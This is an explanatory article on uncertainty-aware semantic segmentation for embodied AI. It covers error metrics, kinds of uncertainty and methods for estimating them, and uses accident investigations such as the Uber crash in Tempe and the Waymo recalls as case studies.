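# Uncertainty-aware semantic segmentation as a safeguard for embodied AI perception

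## What does semantic segmentation give a robot?

Semantic segmentation is a computer vision task in which a program assigns each pixel in an image one label from a fixed list, such as "road", "person" or "sky". The program is usually a neural network trained on images whose pixels people have labelled by hand. Robots, drones and driverless cars use the labels to work out where they can go and what they must keep away from. Uncertainty-aware segmentation also gives each pixel a number for how doubtful its label is, so that the machine can act more carefully where its perception is weak.

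*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an engineering congress, defines embodied AI as systems that perceive, decide and act through a physical device. Its examples include cars in traffic, robots that move goods through warehouses and drones that inspect infrastructure. Researchers often extend the term to simulated bodies, as Raychaudhuri and Chang (2025) do in *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI*, a survey of how robots build maps. A good deal of the evidence on robot perception comes from simulators, where experiments are easier to scale up and repeat, and collisions hurt nobody.

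Object detection returns a list of labelled rectangles. A rectangle around a cyclist also includes a fair amount of empty road, and the road itself doesn't fit a rectangle. Semantic segmentation traces the cyclist's outline and labels the road too, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for finding drivable surfaces, telling kinds of terrain apart and separating floor from furniture. But it doesn't separate touching objects of the same kind. Two people standing shoulder to shoulder become one patch of "person", and a bin of tools that a robot arm has to pick from becomes one patch of "tool". A related task, instance segmentation, separates the individual objects, though the single patch is often enough for a robot that only has to stay clear of people.

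### From camera frame to movement

*Perception Matters* (Prasanna, Honerkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical system, in which a simulated robot searches an unfamiliar home for a named kind of object. Each camera frame has 307,200 pixels (640 by 480), and each pixel comes with a depth reading, the distance to the surface at that point. The segmentation network gives each pixel a score for every label. A higher score means a better match, but the scores have no natural scale, so a function called softmax converts each pixel's scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

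Suppose that a delivery robot's network has only three labels and that one pixel receives these scores:

| Label | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.51 |
| Person | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.42 |
| Pavement | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Most systems then keep only the winning label, so the pixel becomes "road". A second pixel with scores of 6, 1 and 0 has softmax probabilities of about 0.99 for road and 0.007 for person, and it also becomes "road". The network gave "person" about sixty times the probability at the first pixel that it did at the second, but later stages receive the same label for both and cannot tell them apart.

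Softmax makes any set of scores look like probabilities, but an output of 0.42 doesn't guarantee that 42 in every 100 such pixels show a person. Prasanna and colleagues note that ready-made segmentation networks are generally overconfident. Training does push the outputs in the right direction, because the standard penalty for each pixel is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the first pixel did show a person, the penalty would be 0.87; if the second did, it would be about 5. But training averages the penalty over all the pixels, so a small figure in front of a wide road contributes little. Gammelli and colleagues describe the usual remedy, giving rare labels extra weight.

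A labelled image still does not tell a robot where anything is. For that the system combines each pixel with its depth reading. Imagine a line running from the camera through the pixel and out into the room; the depth fixes how far along that line the surface lies. If a pixel sits 80 columns to the right of the image centre, the camera's focal length equals 320 pixels and the surface is 4 metres ahead, then the surface is 80/320 × 4 = 1 metre to the right. The system adds the robot's own position and heading, ignores the height, and writes the label into a grid seen from above, the semantic map. Prasanna and colleagues use cells 3 centimetres wide, so this point lands about 133 cells ahead and 33 to the right. *NaviScale* (2026), a more recent navigation system, follows the same route with 5-centimetre cells and keeps a separate layer of the map for each label, next to layers for obstacles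 and explored ground. Two new errors can creep in here. A wrong depth puts a correct label in the wrong place, and so does a wrong estimate of the robot's position. (Prasanna and colleagues gave their simulated robot its exact position, a luxury that real ones lack.)

The camera films the same patch of floor many times, so the system needs a rule for combining the views. Raychaudhuri and Chang list several: overwrite the map cell with the newest result, keep the maximum, take the mean, or train another network to merge them. Overwriting is the simplest and discards the most information. If a cell is labelled "road", then "person", then "road" in three successive frames, the map keeps only the last "road" and loses the disagreement.

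Finally, a planner searches the map for a path, and a controller turns the path into motor commands. These parts run at different speeds. In Gammelli and colleagues' example drone, object detection processes about 30 frames a second, the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, the planner produces ten plans a second and the flight controller sends 200 commands a second. One version of the map can therefore affect five plans and 100 commands. At 5 metres a second, the drone flies 2.5 metres relying on that version before the map updates again.

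Some newer systems replace this chain with a single network that goes from images to actions. With the chain, engineers can inspect and swap individual parts, but as Raychaudhuri and Chang point out, an error in one part carries over into the next.

### How to score a segmentation

The simplest measure is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label. It overstates the performance of any network that does well on large, common things. For example, in an image of 1,000 pixels, 950 show road and 50 show a person. A network labels 20 of the person pixels correctly, but mislabels the other 30 as road and 10 road pixels as person. It gets 960 pixels right, an accuracy of 96%. A network that labels the entire image "road" misses the person completely and still scores 95%.

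Intersection over union, or IoU, is harsher. For one label, it divides the pixels that the network and the human annotators agree on by all the pixels that either of them gave that label:

IoU = hits / (hits + false positives + misses)

For "person", the first network scores 20 / (20 + 10 + 30), or 33%, and the second scores zero. Averaging over the two labels gives a mean IoU of about 65% for the first and 47.5% for the second, a much larger gap than in pixel accuracy.

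Mean IoU is the standard figure in research, and how it is calculated matters for safety. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the usual procedure for ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 labels: add up the counts over all 2,000 test images, compute the IoU of each label, and average the 150 results. Under that rule, one pedestrian who fills 40,000 pixels counts as much as 200 distant pedestrians of 200 pixels each. If a network's IoU for "person" fell from 80% to zero, that label alone would lower the mean by only about half a point. Differences of this size are routine between good models. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports 53.5 on ADE20K for its own general-purpose vision network and 54.8 for a rival, each with only a simple layer added on top (specialised systems score higher). Those two scores don't show which network would be safer near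 people. The same paper observes that errors gather along contours and on thin structures, which matters to drone pilots because thin structures include power lines.

A good score also doesn't guarantee a safe robot. Hurtado and Valada (2024), in *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics*, point out that IoU does not weigh false positives against misses by their importance. If an image has 50 true person pixels, a network that labels them all correctly but adds 10 false positives scores 83%, while one that misses 10 and adds no false positives scores 80%. The scores are close, but the first error might cause a needless detour and the second a collision.

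Safety engineering distinguishes a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no danger, from a missed hazard, which is a danger that triggers no warning. Hurtado and Valada use "false alarm" for single pixels, but for an agent the relevant unit is the event. Hundreds of wrong pixels may cause one unnecessary stop, or have no effect if they lie on a distant hillside, while a few dozen on a child at the kerb may be a missed hazard. The two errors also trade off against each other. A robot that stops at the slightest sign of a person will miss few people, but it will stop unnecessarily so often that it gets little done.

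### Two kinds of doubt

One reason a network can be unsure of a pixel is that the image doesn't contain enough information to classify it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it comes from the scene or the sensor. For example, if the camera moves while capturing a dark coat against dark asphalt at dusk, the coat's edge blurs, and a single pixel can collect light from both coat and road. More training images would not settle which class that pixel belongs to. Human annotators have the same trouble, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that their mistakes tend to fall along such boundaries, so the training labels are also less reliable there.

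Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what a model has learned. It arises, for example, when a network is given a sharp, well-lit image of a horse-drawn cart but its training images contained nothing like it. Training on a few hundred pictures of carts would help a great deal. Softmax is poorly suited to this kind of uncertainty because its probabilities must add up to one over a fixed list of labels. If "cart" is not on the list, the network will still label the cart as something else, such as a car, a wall or a stretch of road.

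The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty entered segmentation largely through Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They trained a network on street scenes and mapped both kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the outlines of objects and for things far from the camera. In one image the network failed to label a footpath, and only epistemic uncertainty rose there. When they increased the training data from a quarter of the street images to all of them, average epistemic uncertainty fell by about 30%, while aleatoric uncertainty rose and then fell without a trend.

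When Kendall and Gal tested the street-trained network on photographs of rooms, epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold and the aleatoric measure more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The second segmentation result fits poorly with their conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar material. Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty is a sound way to think about why a label is doubtful, but the measurements do not separate the causes as cleanly as the definitions do.

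Moving from streets to rooms is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or adjusted a model and those in which it has to work. Most shifts are less extreme. Li and colleagues mention changed lighting, a sensor mounted in another place, and a model trained on high-resolution simulated images that then has to run on an 800-by-600 camera. Shift produces more wrong labels and can also make the warnings about them less reliable. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that rejects doubtful pixels, tests it with three different segmentation networks, and reports that a change of dataset weakened it. This is a problem because a robot most needs a safeguard in unfamiliar conditions.

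### Keep the doubt, pass it on, let it change the action

McAllister and colleagues (2017) argue in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that, because errors in one component of a driverless car carry into the next, each component should measure its uncertainty and pass it on. In the delivery robot, the map cell would then store all three of the pixel's probabilities, including the 0.42 for "person", instead of just the label "road", and update them with each new view. When a cell might well contain a person, the planner leaves more room, slows down, takes another look or falls back on a cautious action such as stopping. Every module has to pass the uncertainty on, and *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020) notes that this is much harder in a chain of separate modules than in a single network, since one module that accepts only finished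 labels loses the uncertainty for all those after it. Kendall and Gal cite the fatal crash of May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They write that a high uncertainty on that label might have led to a better decision and "likely" have avoided the disaster. They did not test this, and it would have required both that the network's uncertainty was high at those pixels and that the car's software responded sensibly to it.

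## How do labelling errors become dangerous actions?

In a 640-by-480 image, a distant person might fill a block 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high, or 1,000 of the 307,200 pixels. A network that labels the whole block "road" loses only about 0.3 percentage points of pixel accuracy on the image. A network that labels the person correctly but places the line between hills and sky two rows too low, all the way across, gets 1,280 pixels wrong and scores slightly worse. Yet only the first error could lead a vehicle to run somebody over, because the position of the skyline would not alter the path of any vehicle on the ground.

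When a segmentation network misses a person, the danger depends on the machine and its speed. If the camera has a focal length of 640 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall who appears 50 pixels high is about 22 metres away. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second takes almost 15 seconds to cover that distance, so at 30 frames a second its network has more than 400 further chances to detect the person, who appears larger as the robot approaches. A car at 45 miles an hour (20 metres a second) covers it in 1.1 seconds and needs 29 metres to stop, even braking hard at 7 metres per second squared. For the car to stop in time, its network must detect the person earlier, when they appear no more than 38 pixels high.

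Speed also affects how much damage a collision does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, investigated Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, a feature that drives a parked car to its owner at low speed. Electrek reports that the regulator counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. At these low speeds, almost all the crashes caused minor property damage, and there were no reported injuries. The figures don't show whether the cars misperceived anything.

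### From a wrong label to a wrong move

A labelling error can become dangerous when the correct and predicted labels call for different clearances. Suppose a planner keeps 1 metre from people and 30 centimetres from posts, and the network labels a person standing still as a post. The robot has the obstacle's position and size right, but it passes so close that one step sideways puts the person in its way. If the network instead labels a post as a person, the robot keeps an extra 70 centimetres away, or gets stuck if the post is in a narrow doorway. Many other labelling errors don't change the robot's path. For example, a planner that keeps 30 centimetres from all furniture takes the same path around a sofa mislabelled as an armchair.

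When a segmentation network misses an object, it often labels those pixels as ground. The depth camera may still detect the object, and a system such as NaviScale, which has a separate layer for obstacles, could steer around it without identifying it. That backup works for objects that stick up, but wet concrete gives much the same depth readings as a dry floor, so the robot may have only the label to rely on.

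Networks also detect objects that aren't there. A network can label a shadow as a kerb, or a life-size figure on a poster as a pedestrian, and make the robot brake or swerve unnecessarily. Whether that hurts anyone depends mostly on who is behind or beside the robot.

An intermittent error, such as a label that flickers between "person" and "post" from one frame to the next, does little harm if the map averages many views. It does more harm when the software has tied other information to the label, such as a speed or an expected path, and discards that information each time the label changes.

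An early mistake can also affect what the robot sees afterwards. For example, a robot looking for a bed might glimpse a sofa through a doorway, label it "bed", drive over and end its search without ever entering the room where the bed is. A fixed set of test images cannot reproduce this, because the network's answer on one image does not affect which image comes next. Such mistakes may partly explain why simulated robots find more of their targets with perfect labels than with labels from a network.

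### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's recordings.

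The failure was in object detection and tracking, not segmentation. The car carried a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software gave each whole object one label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted where the object would go by combining a goal typical of that label with the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already located it. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to drive along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history and started again.

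| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
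| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software did not predict that she would be in the car's way until the last second and a half. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her sideways movement. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it kept labelling the object as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. It also could not assign anyone the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

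The delay left the car too little room to stop within its automatic braking limit. With 3.9 seconds left, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 miles an hour, so braking at a moderate 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 metres left and needed to brake at roughly 8.4 metres per second squared, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7.

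When a situation called for braking beyond the system's limits, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. In this case it couldn't, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

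The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone, not the changing labels. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In a separate finding, the agency faulted Uber for not managing the foreseeable risk that the system could fail to classify a pedestrian and predict her path.

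The car, a Volvo, also came with its own emergency braking, but this safeguard switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

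After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. It also accounted for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, phased out the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when it could only soften an impact. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is the company's own estimate, made when it already knew the details of the accident, and it doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes.

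Still, the first change points to a remedy that doesn't depend on a perfect classifier. The sensors had located the woman for more than five seconds. If the software had kept a single track of her positions under all its competing labels, that track would have been evidence that something was moving sideways towards the car's lane, even if the software couldn't identify it. The rapid switching between labels was also a sign that the classification was uncertain, but the car did not slow down in response.

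### Braking for nothing

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation, begun in February 2022, of about 695,000 Tesla cars for what drivers call phantom braking. Drivers complained that their cars slowed suddenly while a driver-assistance system controlled the speed. Typically a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead of it in the lane. Losing 15 miles an hour in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, around half the limit Uber had set for its test car.

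NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, and identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA judged that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem, and the number of incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

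NHTSA doesn't trace these false alarms to a particular perception error. It notes that many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and that some of Tesla's data fitted the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Both observations are consistent with software that mistook a shadow for an obstacle, but they don't prove it. NHTSA also states that closing the case doesn't rule out a safety defect.

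The record suggests that a brief false alarm is usually much less harmful than a missed pedestrian, but false alarms can still be dangerous. The drivers of these Teslas could cancel the braking with one foot, but a driverless car has no driver to do that. False alarms can do their worst damage indirectly, by leading people to weaken or ignore the safeguard that raised them. In Tempe, a pause that engineers had added for fear of needless braking held back the brakes in a real emergency.

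### Closed lanes, floodwater and school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has had repeated trouble with freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,871 cars, contains the company's account of the first series of incidents. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so it attributes the entries at least partly to perception.

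Its explanation is less definite for 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The stated cause is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Wrong priorities could have led to a wrong decision even if the perception was correct, whereas a failure to recognise the zone would mean the planner never had the right information.

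Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition and changed the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone.

Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's motor vehicle department restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then took its cars off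 all freeways and issued a new recall of 4,488 vehicles, but it had no permanent fix by the end of November.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's account, a car may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances and keep driving. It is unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them but prioritised something else. It is also unclear whether the rule about slowing down took effect. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and Rivers cites its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The entries were dangerous mainly because the cars could have hit people working behind the cones.

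In other recalls, the stated fault comes after detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars on faster roads that could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Claims Journal reports that most of the known school bus violations happened after Waymo installed its remedy. Better labelling of water or buses would not obviously have prevented either fault. A vehicle's decisions can also add to the harm once an accident has begun, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023.

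A second Waymo recall of November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The software may have lost information it had a moment earlier, much as in Tempe, but the account does not establish that. The cause is also unsettled for a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations.

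The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, may fail to detect that its own perception has deteriorated and so fail to warn the driver properly (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In March 2026 NHTSA closed a preliminary investigation into crashes in poor visibility, which covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and opened a follow-up covering about 3.2 million. If the allegation is right, a driver could be relying on the system when it should have warned them.

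## How can a segmentation network report its own uncertainty?

Software can warn a driver about failing perception only if it can measure how uncertain its labels are. The simplest measures use the softmax probabilities that the network already produces. The easiest takes each pixel's highest probability as its confidence, so the delivery robot's two "road" pixels have confidences of 0.51 and 0.99.

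Entropy takes all the probabilities into account. For a pixel with K possible labels, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all the labels are equally likely. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 however many labels there are. The doubtful road pixel (0.51, 0.42, 0.07) has an entropy of 1.29 bits out of a possible 1.58, or 0.81 after normalising. The confident one scores 0.05.

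The two measures don't always agree. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum but entropies of 1 and 1.5 bits. Neither measure depends on what the labels mean. A pixel split evenly between road and pavement has the same entropy as one split evenly between road and person, so a planner still needs the class probabilities.

Both measures take almost no computation, but they are only as reliable as the softmax probabilities, which tend to be overconfident. Engineers can soften the probabilities after training, usually with temperature scaling, but this only partly corrects the problem. If a network gives a horse-drawn cart the same scores as an ordinary stretch of road, no formula applied to those scores can distinguish the two.

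### Comparing several predictions

Another approach is to make several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout does this with one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. With Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the image through the network T times, and average the softmax probabilities from each pass:

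p̄ = (1/T) × (sum of the T sets of probabilities)

The entropy of p̄ then serves as the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani introduced the method in 2016 as a low-compute approximation to a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of just one.

*Deep Monocular Hazard Detection for Safe Small Body Landing* (Driver, Tomita and colleagues, 2023) uses Monte Carlo dropout to look for safe landing spots in photographs of an asteroid. The network zeroes values with a probability of one half and makes eight passes per image. It applies dropout only in the central layers, because earlier work found that putting it after every layer stops a complex network from learning enough. A weakness of the method is that changing the dropout rate or placement changes the uncertainties for the same image.

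Test-time augmentation flips or rescales the image, runs each version through the unchanged network, reverses the flips and averages the results. A robot with a video camera could also compare its current prediction with those from earlier frames. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested this and found it useful in only some settings. Working out where each pixel was in the earlier frames takes extra computation. The method detected unfamiliar objects very well, but the test favoured it because the objects had been inserted into the final frame only.

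A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, each from different random weights and with the training images in a different order, so they learn somewhat different solutions. The system averages their probabilities just as it averages dropout passes. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of prediction on lung scans and street scenes. It found that ensembles of five networks were the most dependable across tasks, and that test-time augmentation, which needs less computation, was often an adequate substitute.

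Ensembles need several times as much training, memory and running time as a single network. They also need varied training data. If every member trained on the same few images of a tidy workshop, all of them may make the same mistake in an untidy one, and their agreement will look like certainty. Römer, Lederer and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Vision-Based Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning based on Probabilistic Semantic Segmentation* when training a robot arm to avoid obstacles, including a human hand. They replaced the backgrounds of their training images and applied random combinations of seven other alterations, such as erasing parts of the obstacle, which made the dataset 20 times larger. Such changes help only with the kinds of variety that engineers think to add.

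### Two pixels with the same entropy

Several predictions can also reveal disagreement, which a single prediction cannot. Suppose an ensemble has two members and each pixel is either "road" or "person".

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| First member | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Second member | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.05, 0.95) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
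| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

The averages are identical, but at pixel A both members are undecided, while at pixel B each is nearly certain and they contradict each other. The last three rows of the table follow a standard formula:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

For pixel B, each member has an entropy of −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05), or 0.29 bits. Subtracting that from 1 bit leaves a mutual information of 0.71 bits. As *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) explains, mutual information measures how much the prediction would change if one knew which member was correct. At pixel A it would not change, because both members give the same answer.

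Researchers usually treat the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Under this interpretation, pixel A might show a dark coat at dusk, and pixel B might show something the training images hardly covered.

The two might call for different responses. If the image is too poor to settle the question, the robot could move to a better viewpoint, switch on a light or use another sensor. If the model lacks experience, a sharper view of the same object may not help, and it makes more sense to ask a person or save the image for future training. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) describes a vision system that switches to another model when epistemic uncertainty is high and aleatoric uncertainty is low, because the image is then clean and the current model is the likely problem. Until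 a robot has resolved the doubt, though, it should be equally careful to avoid both pixels, since each has an even chance of belonging to a person.

### Can the split be trusted?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the formula's two parts don't measure what their names suggest. In a very large ensemble with two labels, a measure of ignorance should be highest when the members' probabilities for "person" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. But the mutual information is then only about 0.28 bits, compared with a full bit when half the members give "person" a probability of 0 and the other half give it 1.

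They also object to the aleatoric half, the average member entropy, because it estimates the image's ambiguity from models that may be wrong. At pixel B, the 0.29 bits come from two networks, at least one of which is badly mistaken. If a better-trained network would have given (0.5, 0.5), the true ambiguity is 1 bit, and the formula has counted most of it as epistemic uncertainty.

Other formulas avoid some of these problems. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits uncertainty by variance, one label at a time. If p is a member's probability for "person" and p̄ is the average over the members, the total p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p(1 − p), which is aleatoric, plus the variance of p, which is epistemic. Both pixels have a total of 0.25. At pixel A all of it is aleatoric, and at pixel B 0.0475 is aleatoric and 0.2025 epistemic.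 A separate figure for "person" is useful when a robot's errors about people matter more than its errors about kerbs. But the figure still depends on the same members, and if they all make the same mistake, the variance is zero.

Kahl and colleagues tested the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal had compared average uncertainty between datasets, but Kahl and colleagues checked whether they could use the scores to pick out individual images from an unfamiliar source. They also checked whether aleatoric scores were high where the correct label was ambiguous, using data with known ambiguity: artificial images of blurred spheres, lung scans that four people had outlined independently, and street scenes in which they had randomly swapped some labels.

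Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty mostly worked on the artificial images. On the lung scans, the epistemic score often rose where the annotators disagreed, which it should not do. On the street scenes, the aleatoric score was generally better than the epistemic one at finding the swapped labels, but how well it did so varied greatly between methods, and most methods assigned too much uncertainty to object borders. On every dataset, the epistemic score was better than the alternatives at its main purpose, separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Total entropy was consistently a good choice for finding badly segmented images among familiar ones, because either kind of uncertainty can cause a mistake.

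Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "a modeling convention", because the same doubt can count as either depending on the model and its inputs. The ambiguity of the dark coat at dusk can't be removed with an ordinary camera, but it might be with a thermal one. The evidence supports using mutual information as a warning of unfamiliar conditions, but not letting a robot treat a pixel as harmless because most of its uncertainty is classed as one type.

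### One pass instead of many

Running a network five or ten times per image takes time that a moving robot may not have, so researchers have looked for ways to get a similar warning from a single pass. An evidential network replaces softmax with a layer that outputs an amount of evidence for each label, a number that is zero or higher. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of label probabilities is. With C labels and evidence e for each, the calculation is:

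- α = e + 1 for each label
- S = the sum of all the α values
- probability of a label = its α divided by S
- uncertainty u = C / S

Suppose a pixel has evidence of 1 for road, 1 for person and 0 for pavement. The α values are 2, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and u is 3/5, or 0.6. Another pixel has evidence of 39, 39 and 19. Its probabilities are the same, but u is only 0.03. The second pixel's u is lower because the network has far more evidence about it, even though that evidence leaves its class ambiguous.

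Evidential networks are hard to train because people can label an image with the right classes but not with the right amounts of evidence. The network learns these amounts only indirectly, from a training formula that rewards evidence for correct labels and penalises it for wrong ones. Results vary widely. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, found an evidential network the worst of five options and had to add a second output head to stop its segmentation from deteriorating badly. Hammam (2026), in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, reports that a different Dirichlet design made fewer overconfident mistakes and segmented better than the baseline models. Hammam also uses S to identify unknown objects. The good results suggest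 that the idea can work, but developers can't assume that a particular version will.

Distance-based methods use the network's features, the list of numbers that describes each pixel just before the final layer. Suppose there is only one feature, and in the training images it clusters around +2 for road pixels and −2 for person pixels, with a standard deviation of 1. If the final layer sets the road score minus the person score to twice the feature, a typical road pixel gets a softmax probability of 98% for road. A pixel from an unfamiliar object with a feature of +10 gets more than 99.9999%, although it is eight standard deviations from the average road pixel in the training images. Softmax confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the labels, even where there were no training data.

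Measuring the distance to the nearest cluster catches this case. With many features, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

In this formula, z is the pixel's list of features, μ is the average for a label, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Density methods turn the same information into a probability, with higher uncertainty for features that were rarer in training. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation than an ensemble, though their survey covers classification in general, not robot perception. The methods fail when the network assigns familiar features to an unfamiliar object. If it relies mostly on colour and texture, a grey tarpaulin's features could fall in the middle of the asphalt cluster.

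Goan and Fookes (2023), in *Uncertainty in Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on Embedded Systems*, took a middle course and made only the last layer Bayesian. They kept the rest of a trained network fixed, trained the last layer for another 5,000 steps, and recorded how much each of its weights moved about. Each weight then has an average and a variance. A label's score is a weighted sum of the pixel's features, so its variance is roughly

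variance of the score = σ² + sum of (feature² × variance of its weight)

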